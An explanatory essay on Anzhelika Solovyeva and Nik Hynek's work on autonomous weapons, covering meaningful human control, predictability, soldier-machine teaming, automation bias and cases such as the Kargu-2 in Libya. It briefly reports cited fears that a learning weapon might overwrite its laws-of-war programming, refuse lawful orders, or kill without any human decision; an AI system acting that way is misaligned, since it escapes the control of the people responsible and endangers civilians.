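# Anzhelika Solovyeva and Nik Hynek on human control over autonomous weapons

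## The two authors and the debate over human control

Anzhelika Solovyeva and Nik Hynek are scholars of international security at Charles University in Prague. Since 2018 they have written together about autonomous weapon systems, which choose and attack targets by themselves once switched on. Diplomats, lawyers, soldiers and campaigners have argued about these weapons for well over a decade. Much of the argument is about human control, specifically whether people must be involved in each use of force and what would count as involvement.

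Solovyeva and Hynek come to the debate over human control from the study of arms control. Together they have also written a book on humanitarian disarmament (2020) and an article on human rights and small arms (2022). Much of their work on autonomous weapons is also about politics, namely how a weapon becomes the target of a campaign and why some campaigns win a ban while others stall.

### Their posts and their joint work

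Solovyeva is an assistant professor and deputy head of the Department of Security Studies at Charles University. She now publishes as Angelika Suchanová. Her staff page gives both names and lists arms control, military AI, nuclear deterrence and Russia's approach to military technology among her subjects. Since 2025 she has been an associate editor of *AI & Society*, which had earlier published two of the pair's articles on autonomous weapons.

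Hynek is a professor in the same department. He led a research centre there whose founding project, "Human-Machine Nexus and the Implications for the International Order", ran from 2018 to 2022 and won the status of a Charles University Centre of Excellence. In the pair's 2018 article, "nexus" refers to people and autonomous systems carrying out one operation together, which others usually call human-machine teaming. The centre used the term more loosely. Its researchers worked on artificial intelligence, security order and radicalisation, and also used machine learning to study security.

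The joint texts on autonomous weapons are five:

- *Going Beyond the “Killer Robots” Debate* (2018) sorts the arguments for and against the weapons into six dilemmas. The first concerns whether anyone can predict what the weapons will do; the fourth concerns people and machines in coordinated operations.
- *Autonomous Weapon Systems (AWS)*, an eight-page entry in a Palgrave encyclopedia of security studies (2020), defines the weapons and covers their military usefulness and the moral and legal questions.
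- *Operations of Power in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) weighs the prospects of a ban against the coalitions that block one. It uses a "power-analytical" approach to security regimes that Hynek had set out in an article of 2018.
- *Militarizing Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a book, treats AI as part of a revolution in military affairs and then turns to the politics of regulating autonomous weapons. Routledge, its publisher, gives the copyright year as 2023.
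- *When stigmatization does not work* (2023) explains why the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, had no treaty to show after ten years of work. The two authors put much of the blame on the Campaign's reliance on fear and science-fiction imagery.

Anyone can read the 2018 and 2023 articles in full, and they are the best evidence of what the two authors think. The university's catalogue has abstracts of the 2021 article and the book, the publisher lists the book's chapters, and the encyclopedia entry has a one-sentence public summary. The gap in what is publicly available is probably smaller than it looks, because three chapters in the second half of the book, on dilemmas, the Campaign and operations of power, have titles that closely match those of the three articles. The first half, where Hynek and Solovyeva describe autonomous weapons as "multi-layered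 composite systems", has no openly available counterpart.

Neither Solovyeva's list of works nor Charles University's list for Hynek includes a joint text on autonomous weapons published after 2023. The closest is a 2025 article by Hynek and three other colleagues on public acceptance of autonomous and remotely piloted drones in civil and military use. In 2024 Solovyeva published a book on technology in Russian strategic culture, and in 2026 Hynek published an article on the security threats of combining synthetic biology with AI. The two still work together on a civilian project, CZDEMOS4AI, a Czech programme that Hynek leads and that runs until 2029. It is building four AI assistants, and Solovyeva works on the one for security and media, according to *Local, verifiable, under human oversight* (2026), a report by the Prague AI network prg.ai.

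Their joint position on these weapons therefore dates from January 2023 at the latest, and the diplomatic debate has broadened since. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes in its 2026 yearbook that policymakers used to discuss military AI mainly in terms of autonomous weapons but have paid increasing attention to military AI in general since 2023.

Solovyeva and Hynek present themselves as analysts of the debate. In their 2018 article, they declined to take sides and contrasted other people's arguments. Many of its starkest sentences, such as those about robots "running amok", therefore come from cited opponents of the weapons, and anyone quoting the article has to check whose claim they are quoting. In 2023, Solovyeva and Hynek were much more critical of the Campaign but said they did not dispute the case for banning lethal machine autonomy.

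### Autonomous weapons and the loop

Most people in the debate start from a definition by the US Department of Defense, which Solovyeva and Hynek quote. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Engaging a target means attacking it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, and the advocacy group Human Rights Watch use close variants of this definition.

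This definition depends on who selects and attacks targets, so a weapon can qualify however simple its software is, even if it cannot learn. The definition therefore covers many weapons that armies already own, such as Israel's Iron Dome rocket-defence system, Germany's MANTIS air-defence guns, and Britain's Brimstone missile in one of its modes. It arguably covers landmines too.

Britain's Ministry of Defence defined autonomous weapons much more narrowly than the Pentagon. Its doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that could understand "higher level intent and direction". No weapon then in existence could do this, so under the British definition there was nothing yet to regulate. A House of Lords committee complained that the definition was out of step with everyone else's. Solovyeva and Hynek also define the class more narrowly than the Pentagon does, but on different grounds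 from the British.

A second set of terms describes the person's role in an attack. Military writers picture the attack as a loop of decisions and ask whether a human is in the loop, on it or out of it.

A person is in the loop when the weapon cannot attack until that person approves. The American MQ-9 Reaper drone, for example, can fly itself to a set of coordinates, but a remote operator watching a screen decides when to fire and at what. A person is on the loop when the weapon attacks by itself but that person supervises it and can stop it. The standard example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. People are out of the loop when nobody approves or supervises the attack. Israel's Harpy drone fits this description about as well as any familiar weapon. It circles for hours, picks up the signal of an enemy radar and destroys the radar by flying into it.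 Even with the Harpy, people choose the search area and set the parameters beforehand, so they are out of the loop only once the search has begun.

These terms describe how a weapon is used better than they describe the weapon itself. South Korea built the SGR-A1, a stationary armed robot, to replace or assist the sentries who watch the demilitarised zone on its northern border. Solovyeva and Hynek point out that in its unsupervised mode, the robot classes any human it detects there as a target. If a supervisor with a stop button oversaw the same robot, it would fall into a different category without any change to its hardware.

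The loop terminology also has some political importance. The original call by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Solovyeva and Hynek reproduce, was to prohibit taking the human "out-of-the-loop" in targeting and attack decisions. Read literally, that prohibition would not cover a Phalanx under human supervision.

### "Meaningful human control"

The Campaign's members formed it in October 2012 and launched it publicly the following year. Solovyeva and Hynek counted more than sixty organisations in it in 2018 and almost two hundred in their 2023 article. In 2014 the Campaign got its subject onto the agenda of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva. The online course unit *Autonomy in weapons systems* calls the speed of this extraordinary, but the treaty the Campaign wanted did not follow.

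Article 36 is a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty provision that obliges states to review new weapons. In 2013 it began circulating papers arguing that international law should require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The idea appealed to a number of states that had shown little interest in a pre-emptive ban.

The phrase was appealing partly because it needs no technical knowledge. A delegate or newspaper reader who could not explain a targeting algorithm could still say that a person ought to be in control of it. The vagueness also helped, because Article 36 had not fixed what "meaningful" required, and a government could endorse the words while reading its own policy into them. Diplomats often value such ambiguity because it keeps parties in negotiations they would leave if the text were more precise.

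The phrase also offered a way round the quarrel over definitions. As long as the talks were about banning autonomous weapons, delegates first had to agree what those were, and the American definition covered weapons that had been in service for years while the British one covered no existing weapon. A requirement of human control can apply to every weapon, so delegates can ask what the operator of a Brimstone missile should know and be able to stop without first deciding whether the missile is autonomous. This is probably the best reason for the phrase's success, though delegates still have to settle what human control requires.

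Supporters of a ban also adopted the phrase "meaningful human control". In 2015 Stephen Hawking, Steve Wozniak, Elon Musk and about a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter against "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) cite the letter in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* as a sign of public alarm. The signatories used the phrase to define what should be prohibited, while some governments treated meaningful human control as an alternative to prohibition.

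In 2019 the states in the CCW endorsed a set of guiding principles, one of which holds that human beings must remain responsible for decisions on the use of lethal force, but they agreed on little else. Responsibility is a weaker requirement than control, since a state can hold a commander responsible for an attack that the commander had no means of stopping. The debate was still unsettled in 2025. In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) observed that most policy proposals on AI-enabled weapons rely heavily on meaningful human control or "appropriate human judgment". Davidovic argued that people can exert such control in various ways and that workable policy needs a careful taxonomy of them.

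The phrase "meaningful human control" leaves two questions open. The first is what people should control, and the answer determines whether the Harpy, a drone built to attack only radars, meets the requirement. If people must control the weapon, it does, because they designed it to attack nothing else. If they must control the operation, it also does, because a commander picks the area and the hour. But if they must control each attack, as Article 36 asked, it does not, because no person decides to hit a particular radar, with whatever happens to stand next to it. Some scholars would widen the object of control further. In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a collection of essays, Lucy Suchman extends the frame of meaningful human control from military operations to democratic governance.

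Whether a person is in or out of the loop can be a misleading measure of how much control they have. An operator who must approve every strike is in the loop, but may control very little if they have ten seconds to decide, a machine's recommendation and no separate view of the target. Automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output too much, reduces that control further. A commander who sends a Harpy against the only radar in an empty stretch of desert, after studying the area, is out of the loop during the attack but may have a far better idea than the operator of what is about to happen.

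It is also not obvious that every weapon needs the same amount of human control. Iron Dome's freedom to fire at rockets has drawn little objection at the Geneva talks, but the same freedom would be more contentious in a weapon searching for targets over a town. The ICRC and the researchers Heather Roff and Paul Scharre have proposed different answers about how much control is needed.

In their 2018 article, Solovyeva and Hynek tie human control to the ability to understand and predict what a weapon will do. They call this a core concern underlying several of their other dilemmas. If the people in charge cannot foresee how the weapon will behave, letting them approve or stop an attack may add very little control.

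## The 2018 article: can people control these weapons and fight beside them?

The first and fourth of the six dilemmas in Solovyeva and Hynek's 2018 article bear directly on human control. The first is about predictability, and the fourth is about soldiers fighting beside machines. The other four are about removing human feeling and judgement from killing, reducing the enemy to an object, the effects on strategy and international stability, and whether the weapons could operate within the law.

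For each dilemma, Solovyeva and Hynek set out an argument against deploying the weapons and then a counter-argument. Their 396 endnotes show who holds each view, and some writers are cited on both sides. Michael Schmitt, a lawyer then at the US Naval War College, wrote to rebut Human Rights Watch's case for a ban, but he also warned that an enemy might hack a weapon and turn it on civilians.

The article covers only weapons that could operate without human control or supervision in "dynamic, unstructured" surroundings, choose and attack targets by themselves, and go on the offensive. In 2018 Solovyeva and Hynek held that no such weapon yet existed. They treated defensive guns like the Phalanx as forerunners, because these fire only within tight limits. Their definition leaves out the settings where a weapon's behaviour is easiest to predict, which makes both dilemmas harder.

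### Can anyone predict what the weapon will do?

The case against the weapons starts with a choice between two kinds of software. If programmers set the rules in advance, the weapon may fail in a situation they did not imagine. Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney, in a 2008 report for the US Office of Naval Research, held that nobody can program a robot for every eventuality, least of all in war. The philosopher Michał Klincewicz divided the difficulty into two problems. A machine has to work out which facts around it matter, which people do easily and computers do badly. It also needs an accurate internal picture of the people and objects in front of it, which dust, poor light or an explosion can distort. Tests are of limited help because a test range is more orderly than a battlefield.

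Software that learns can cope with new situations, but people can then no longer predict what it will do. Andreas Matthias described machines that change their own operating rules while in use. Lin and colleagues doubted that anyone could predict with reasonable certainty what a robot that learns would learn, and they feared it might overwrite the part of its program that contains the laws of war.

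Solovyeva and Hynek discuss learning under the heading of super-intelligence, alongside self-replicating robots and a "robot revolution". This makes the problem look more remote than it is, because a weapon that keeps adjusting its target recognition after launch can become unpredictable in this way without being very intelligent.

Ordinary faults add to the difficulty. A robot may run on millions of lines of code by many programmers, none of whom knows the whole program, so parts of it may interact in ways nobody has tested. The roboticist Noel Sharkey was more worried about encounters between enemy machines. He wrote that when a weapon meets a hostile device running unknown software, the result is "scientifically impossible to predict". Neither side could fix this by testing its own weapons, because each keeps its software secret.

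Sharkey is also the article's source for comparing how fast machines and people decide. Machines can decide in nanoseconds, while people need at least hundreds of milliseconds, or hundreds of millions of nanoseconds. Speed is a separate problem from unpredictability, although Solovyeva and Hynek put the two together. A weapon could behave exactly as expected and still be too fast for a supervisor to stop. People accept this in a Phalanx because they know beforehand what it will shoot at.

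### Control through the developers

Part of the counter-argument compares autonomous weapons with existing weapons and human soldiers. Schmitt (2013) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that weapons have malfunctioned since the catapult. Soldiers are unpredictable too, and Gregory and Diana Noone suggested that software could remove much of that unpredictability from battle. The comparison is fair but limited, because one frightened soldier's mistake does not usually recur across an army, whereas a software fault is in every copy of the weapon.

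The legal scholar Tim McFarland (2016) gives a more ambitious reply in *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems*. He starts from the premise that building an artificially intelligent system is just software development, and that a computer only runs the software people install on it. He argues that when a machine appears to choose between two courses of action, its programmer has already made the choice, even if the machine adapts its behaviour as it goes along. On this view, the behaviour of such machines originates "in the minds of their developers", and it is a mistake to say that a weapon acts independently of people.

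Schmitt also wrote that a fully autonomous system is "never completely human-free", because a designer or operator has to set its parameters. This claim is narrower than the article's subheading, "AWS is never human-free", suggests, because just before the quoted words Schmitt accepted that such a system can operate without anyone exercising control over it. The further claim that the weapons are never free of orders comes from Benjamin Kastan and George Lucas, who argued that the machines would fit into an existing chain of command. Lucas noted that even human commanders seldom have full freedom to act.

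In 2018 Solovyeva and Hynek only reported McFarland's argument, but in their 2023 article they wrote that McFarland had "convincingly argued" the point and relied on it in their own definition of autonomous weapons. They put "decides" in quotation marks when they applied it to a weapon, to avoid suggesting that its software makes independent decisions. They added the qualification that programmers set the initial parameters but learning algorithms define the outputs. This concedes a good deal to the opponents, who say that nobody can predict the output.

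Control at the time of design may not answer a worry about control at the time of attack. Suppose that developers program a weapon to recognise a certain type of army truck, and two years later a commander launches it over a valley where the army is using some of those trucks that week to move wounded civilians. The developers chose the target profile, and McFarland is right that the weapon has no purposes of its own. But if neither the developers nor the commander knew about the wounded civilians, nobody has decided that these trucks are a proper target.

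McFarland's article contains most of this objection. McFarland writes that decisions carried out through an autonomous system depend on what the programmers knew or could foresee when they programmed it. Solovyeva and Hynek cite that passage in their case against the weapons. In their case for the weapons, they cite the passage about developers' minds, and their notes give the same page for both. McFarland also observes that training a system on examples is error-prone, because real situations always differ from the examples in some way. The article's abstract describes control and responsibility moving from the traditional decision-makers to the people who develop and deploy the system. This is close to what the opponents fear, because it means soldiers lose some control over the attack.

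The laws of war make the gap between design and attack more serious. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a commander who activates such a weapon will not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, and so must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful. The judgement has to cover the whole area and period of operation, and allow for any relevant, reasonably foreseeable change between activation and strike. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings. A weapon that keeps learning after activation may make this judgement impossible, because its user cannot predict or explain what it will do.

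The ICRC wants a new treaty, and its reading of the law supports that aim. Still, it is hard to see how a developer could make this judgement for the commander, because so much of it depends on the time and place.

Schmitt's better answer, compared with the one about designers, was that the weapons militaries then envisaged would attack only targets that met set criteria, inside an area chosen by human operators. People would exercise control when they activated the weapon, and could look at the actual terrain before doing so. That may well be enough for the Harpy over an empty desert. It is less convincing for the weapons in the 2018 article, which would work in changing and unstructured surroundings, where a commander's information can be out of date within minutes.

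McFarland's argument therefore answers the fear that a weapon will form its own aims, and it helps to show that people remain responsible for what the weapon does. It does not show that anyone can foresee a particular attack, which is the subject of the first dilemma, and Solovyeva and Hynek did not claim in 2023 that it did. They used it successfully to distinguish real weapons from the Terminator.

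### Soldiers and machines in one operation

The fourth dilemma begins with a forecast that autonomous weapons will join human armies before they replace them, if they ever do. Some soldiers would then fight beside machines. The philosopher Robert Sparrow raises the main objection, which is that robots meant to keep people safe will start to put them in danger.

Solovyeva and Hynek take the idea of automation bias from Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* and apply it to the belief in a "push-button" war, in which one side kills at a distance and risks none of its own people. Sparrow described how a government could start a war expecting its machines to win it, then have to send in soldiers when the machines fail or the enemy adapts. The same can happen on a single mission if a squad relies on a robot that breaks down. In this version, the people who plan the fighting trust the machine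 too much, as does any operator at a screen.

The robots' cost can also put soldiers in danger. Lin and colleagues estimated that one robot costs from $100,000 to millions of dollars, and it may also carry valuable intelligence. Sparrow expected that commanders would sometimes risk soldiers to defend, repair or recover one. Sharkey noted that soldiers often treat robots as fellow warriors and are sometimes prepared to risk their lives to save them, so they may do so without being ordered to.

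The article has only one sentence on the issue most directly related to control. Several robots may have to work together with crewed vehicles and surveillance devices, and according to Lin and colleagues, the "proper architecture for control" was still unclear. For example, a squad leader might want a robot to hold its position while a remote operator wants it to advance, so someone must decide beforehand whose instruction counts.

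Friendly fire is a more familiar danger. Kastan warned that a robot that can't tell targets apart would be prone to it. Peter Asaro argued that programmers would struggle to put the boundary between friend and foe into code because it is poorly defined.

Lin and colleagues also feared that a robot might refuse a legitimate order that conflicted with its programming. Elsewhere in the article, the human ability to disobey an illegal order counts as a reason to keep people in combat. A robot built to obey the laws of war should also refuse some orders, but it would sometimes misjudge the situation, so every safeguard against unlawful orders would risk making it refuse lawful ones during a fight.

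The last objection is about trust within the squad. Lin and colleagues thought that soldiers might support each other less if they knew robots' cameras were recording them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin considers the same cameras an advantage, because a robot that reports abuses could reduce them. Solovyeva and Hynek discuss Arkin's view under a different dilemma and do not connect it to this objection. Both views could be right, since the loyalty that makes soldiers support each other in combat can also keep them from reporting a crime.

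Defenders of the weapons respond to these objections by pointing to the safety of soldiers. Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur who was critical of the weapons, acknowledged that protecting personnel is the primary reason for developing unmanned systems. Machines can take over dull, dirty and dangerous jobs. Arkin added that they could reduce psychiatric harm among the troops who deploy them. Klincewicz expected fewer friendly-fire incidents, because machines do not suffer battle fatigue or decide to act outside the chain of command.

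The defenders also expect a lighter mental load for operators and supervisors. A US Defense Science Board task force, which Schmitt quotes, made this claim in 2012, but only "with proper design". That condition matters because a lighter load can be hard to tell apart from automation bias, since an operator who has stopped checking the machine's work also has less to do.

The critics and defenders are partly discussing different situations. The critics are concerned with mixed units, where people stand close to armed machines and depend on them. Much of the benefit the defenders promise comes from taking people out of those units. A robot that clears a minefield alone protects soldiers very well, but it is hardly teaming with them. The defence is weaker for soldiers who stay beside the machines, where much depends on whether they can keep their own judgement while using the machine's output.

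### How well soldiers judge a machine's advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on that question. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each participant tried to identify a military target, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change the answer. This design measures automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust.

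The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI probably helped, though they say they cannot prove it.

There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The cadets were volunteers from an introductory course, 45% of those invited, and they spent a median of 12 minutes on a survey in which a wrong answer harmed nobody. They were future officers who did not face the fatigue or pressure of a real command post. Most importantly, the experiment concerned decision-support software that only gave advice, while the weapons in the 2018 article would attack without human approval.

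With those limits, the result supports the defenders in the fourth dilemma. It weakens the argument from automation bias because it suggests that people with military training can use a machine's advice without simply deferring to it. The cadets did better than the public, but they may still have had some of the bias. The result has no bearing on robot recovery, friendly fire or squad trust.

Research outside the military has produced similar findings. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. People seem to check a machine more carefully when they know the work and care about the result.

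How the machine presents its advice also matters. In the civilian experiments in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI system's wrong answers to difficult questions adopted them more often than not. The pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the system's answer. A targeting system could perhaps similarly have the operator identify a vehicle before it shows its own identification, though this would be somewhat slower.

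Armies may not want to accept that drawback. Kahn and colleagues report that one American corps, using a target identification program called the Maven Smart System, needed twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed over two thousand support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the American war against Iran, the system reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

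The 2018 article lists excessive trust among the dangers of teaming but leaves out too little trust, which can also be deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode the system. A soldier working with a machine has to know when to believe it, and a better machine may make that harder to learn. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

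## How they grade weapon autonomy, from landmines to the Kargu-2

Solovyeva and Hynek do not count software that only advises a soldier as an autonomous weapon, however much the soldier defers to it. They defined autonomous weapons in 2018 and again, more carefully, in 2023.

### Two definitions

In 2018, Solovyeva and Hynek used the term autonomous weapon system (AWS) only for weapons that could select and attack targets without supervision in open environments, and could do so offensively. These weapons also had to rely on artificial intelligence, which might be able to learn.

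These conditions excluded the armed drones of the time. Solovyeva and Hynek thought "uninhabited" described a Predator better than "unmanned", because its crew had only moved to a distant control room and still chose its targets. The conditions also excluded air-defence guns, which one of their sources had likened to "extensions of electric fences".

Some of the conditions are a problem because they describe where and why people use a weapon rather than the weapon itself. The SGR-A1, South Korea's robot sentry, failed to qualify because it stands in a zone that people may not enter. Its owners could change that by moving it.

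In their 2023 article, Solovyeva and Hynek replaced these conditions with a scheme that they credit to challenges from two anonymous reviewers. They call the scheme heuristic and accept that software improvements can change a weapon's place in it.

The scheme has two scales. One measures how much of the kill chain (detecting, tracking and engaging a target) the weapon completes by itself. Some weapons only help, for instance by navigating, while a person decides to fire. Others complete the chain against objects, which Solovyeva and Hynek call "non-lethal engagement", and a third group completes it against people.

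The other scale measures how complex the weapon's independent behaviour is. Many weapons follow a script, a plan of action that people fixed in advance. Solovyeva and Hynek use "script" for both a program with advanced sensors and the simple mechanism of a mine that explodes when someone steps on it. More complex weapons adapt their behaviour to the situation and to what they have learned.

| Share of the kill chain | Follows a script | Adapts or learns |
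|---|---|---|
| Supporting functions only | Predator and Reaper drones | F-35 sensor software; Reaper with planned object recognition |
| Attacks objects by itself | Harpy, Patriot | Bylina, a Russian electronic warfare system |
| Attacks people by itself | Landmine, SGR-A1 | Kalashnikov fire control module, Kargu-2 (both as reported) |

Only the weapons in the last row and last column are AWS in the 2023 sense. They can "select" a human target, "decide" to attack it and then attack, with no human step in between. Solovyeva and Hynek also call them "lethally capable AI".

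Either scale alone would include weapons that Solovyeva and Hynek think belong elsewhere. Landmines would qualify if killing without a human step were enough. The F-35 fighter, whose software merges scattered sensor readings into one picture for the pilot, would qualify on the basis of AI alone, as would China's nuclear submarines once they had the planned software to ease their commanders' mental load. Using both scales is the most useful part of the scheme, because it shows that a military can put AI into many weapons without letting any of them decide to kill.

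Solovyeva and Hynek discuss a Russian air-defence control system among the AI weapons that engage objects by themselves. It fits badly there, because it would analyse the situation and issue recommendations, which sounds like a supporting function. Bylina is a better example, because it would find enemy radios and radars, choose how to suppress them and direct the jamming stations without human intervention.

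### Weapons that follow a script

The landmine is the simple weapon that comes closest to an AWS. It needs no operator to set it off, and it cannot tell a soldier from a child. Solovyeva and Hynek do not count it as an AWS because it does not "decide" to explode. Pressure triggers it, and people chose where to put it. A fire-and-forget missile is further from being an AWS, since a pilot identifies the target before the missile locks on.

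The Predator and the Reaper are at the low end of both scales because they are independent mainly in navigation, a scripted task, and leave the firing to an operator. The AI planned for the Reaper would help the operator recognise objects, which would make the drone's supporting functions more complex but leave its share of the kill chain unchanged.

Israel's Harpy completes the kill chain on its own, so Human Rights Watch regarded it as a precursor to AWS. Solovyeva and Hynek exclude it from AWS on both scales because humans set its task in advance and it targets radars rather than people.

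They put Patriot, the American missile-defence system, in the same position. They describe such defence batteries as stationary systems that carry out pre-programmed actions within tight limits, in fairly controlled surroundings and mainly against inanimate targets.

"Non-lethal" is a misleading label for these weapons. The Harpy dives into radars and explodes, which can kill their crews. The label is based on the intended target and leaves out the people nearby. Solovyeva and Hynek see part of the problem. They accept that an anti-aircraft system such as Russia's S-300 could be lethal against crewed aircraft, though they considered such cases rare and poorly confirmed. They do not extend the point to Patriot, whose crews mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen.

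Solovyeva and Hynek consider the SGR-A1 the most significant precursor because its targets are people. Some accounts say it can tell humans from animals and recognise a friend who speaks the right access code. Solovyeva and Hynek think these abilities are still primitive, since the robot reportedly relies on movement detectors and thermal imaging to lock on to anything of human size.

Solovyeva and Hynek class the SGR-A1 as scripted because its surroundings, more than its design, limit the script. Nobody may enter the zone it guards, so anyone it detects there is supposed to be a legitimate target. They add that its autonomous mode is optional and that people supervise it through cameras.

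### The Kalashnikov module

Solovyeva and Hynek's fullest example of lethally capable AI is a fire control module from Russia's Kalashnikov Group, which the company can fit to all its combat modules. In autonomous mode, it would scan an area, distinguish people from machines, rank the targets, calculate how many shots each needs and open fire. If unarmed people appeared, it would direct its fire away from them. Its software uses artificial neural networks and would keep learning during operation.

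Solovyeva and Hynek advise caution about such reports. Software still struggled to tell a man with a rifle from a man with a walking stick, or an active fighter from one who had surrendered. They also note that a person switches the module on in the company's video, and infer that using it would be a tactical decision made on the battlefield.

Solovyeva and Hynek keep "select" in quotation marks even here, partly because people train the software to select. Their example is an early program that learned to find tanks in aerial photographs. People decided that it should look for tanks and trained it on fifty pictures with tanks and fifty without. When they tested it on a hundred new pictures, it reportedly "exceeded all expectations".

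Solovyeva and Hynek also use degrees of self-awareness to distinguish these weapons from those in science fiction. They write that an AI-equipped weapon can respond to stimuli and to its interactions with its surroundings, and perhaps keep track of time. They find it hard to imagine, at least for now, a weapon that reasons about its own goals, as the machines in *The Terminator* do.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

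The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. Solovyeva and Hynek give it as one of two examples of lethally capable AI, and it is the only one for which they cite a combat report. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya sent that report to the Security Council with its *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021).

The panel was describing fighting near Tripoli in March 2020, when forces of the UN-backed government drove back General Khalifa Haftar's troops. In a passage reproduced in the ICRC casebook entry *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that users had programmed the autonomous systems to attack without a data link to an operator, and called this a true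 "fire, forget and find" capability. The phrase refers to a weapon that can guide itself once fired (KPBS, 2021).

The headlines claimed more than this passage proves. The word "or" makes it unclear which weapon made which attack. A drone without a data link may be looking for its own targets or finishing an attack on a target that a person picked before the link went down. The panel wrote that Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties", but it did not state outright that the Kargu-2 had killed anyone, as a news article in the same ICRC entry points out. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) contains the same caution.

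STM rejected the story. Shephard Media covered the denial in *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, and Solovyeva and Hynek quote the claim that the drone "keeps a human in the loop during attacks on targets". But STM also described the Kargu as using machine learning to select and engage targets, according to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*. Both statements can be true if the drone has a manual and an autonomous mode, as KPBS reported. Whether it acted autonomously that day in Libya would then depend on the mode its users chose, which STM's general description of the product doesn't show.

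Solovyeva and Hynek call this condition a "space of ambiguity". States and companies develop such weapons in great secrecy, and a manufacturer may play down a weapon's autonomy to avoid condemnation or exaggerate it to win customers. They suggest that STM may have played down the drone's autonomy, though the company's two descriptions of it seem to do some of both. They also point out that it is difficult to verify after an attack which mode the weapon was in.

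Jascha Bareis and Thomas Christian Bächle also write, in their introduction to *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, that it is often unclear which technologies people mean by AWS and what these can do. The Libyan case has become more famous since 2021, but not much clearer. The Signal's *Terminators* (2025) presents it as the first known use of killer robots to track and kill human beings, based on the same UN report. It may have been, but the public evidence still seems to consist of a few sentences from the panel and a denial from the manufacturer.

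### Autonomous weapons as composite systems

The Kargu-2 also helps explain an idea from Hynek and Solovyeva's book, which presents autonomous weapons as "multi-layered composite systems" in which evolutionary and revolutionary change interact in complex, non-linear ways. They start from the claim that AI does not exist in a complete form. The term covers many techniques, including machine learning, computer vision, speech recognition and combining data from several sensors.

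On this view, an autonomous weapon is presumably made up of parts of different ages: a vehicle, a warhead, sensors and several kinds of software. According to the article in the ICRC entry, the Kargu-2 is essentially a consumer drone for dive-bombing targets that can steer itself by machine vision. None of these parts is revolutionary alone, though the combination may be. The Kalashnikov module is close to being a single part, which the company can add to guns it already makes.

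If this reading is right, new software can change a weapon's position in the scheme without changing anything an inspector could see. A treaty that listed types of weapon would then need revision after every important update.

The book sets all this within the theory of revolutions in military affairs, which are abrupt changes in how armies fight. Most of the writers Hynek and Solovyeva review agree that technology alone is not enough to produce one. One group adds that armies must also change their operations and organisation. Ukraine has been making some of these changes.

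### Attack drones in 2025 and 2026

In 2023 Solovyeva and Hynek concluded that, "according to the existing open-source data", a human operator would remain in the loop or at least on the loop. They finished the article in December 2022, and the open-source data have changed a good deal since then.

The best-documented change is in the last part of a drone's flight. První zprávy's *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (September 2026) reported on standardised tests that Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology cluster, ran with the defence ministry. Drones from seven manufacturers had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving ground target from more than 500 metres away and complete the attack without the pilot. Six of the seven passed and earned a recommendation for purchase. Brave1 also said that hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the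 year.

According to Brave1, the operator still decides whether to activate the autonomous mode, which partly supports Solovyeva and Hynek's view. The operator is in the loop when the drone locks on but may be out of it a few seconds later. Automatic guidance is most useful when jamming has cut the connection, and an operator without a connection cannot call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

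There are also reports of drones that find targets for themselves. Коваленко (2025), in *Українські дрони з ШІ змінюють хід війни*, relayed a *Financial Times* account of Ukrainian AI drones striking Russian targets without a pilot, though a person may still have chosen those targets. The Ukrainian drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi made a more specific claim to *New Scientist*, which Шподарева (2026) summarised in *Без оператора і без зв’язку*: drones in a test about two years earlier had found and struck targets by themselves after launch, and may have killed people.

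Ukraine makes a similar accusation against Russia. On 6 July 2026 a small winged drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined the remains of this drone and others believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing *The New York Times*.

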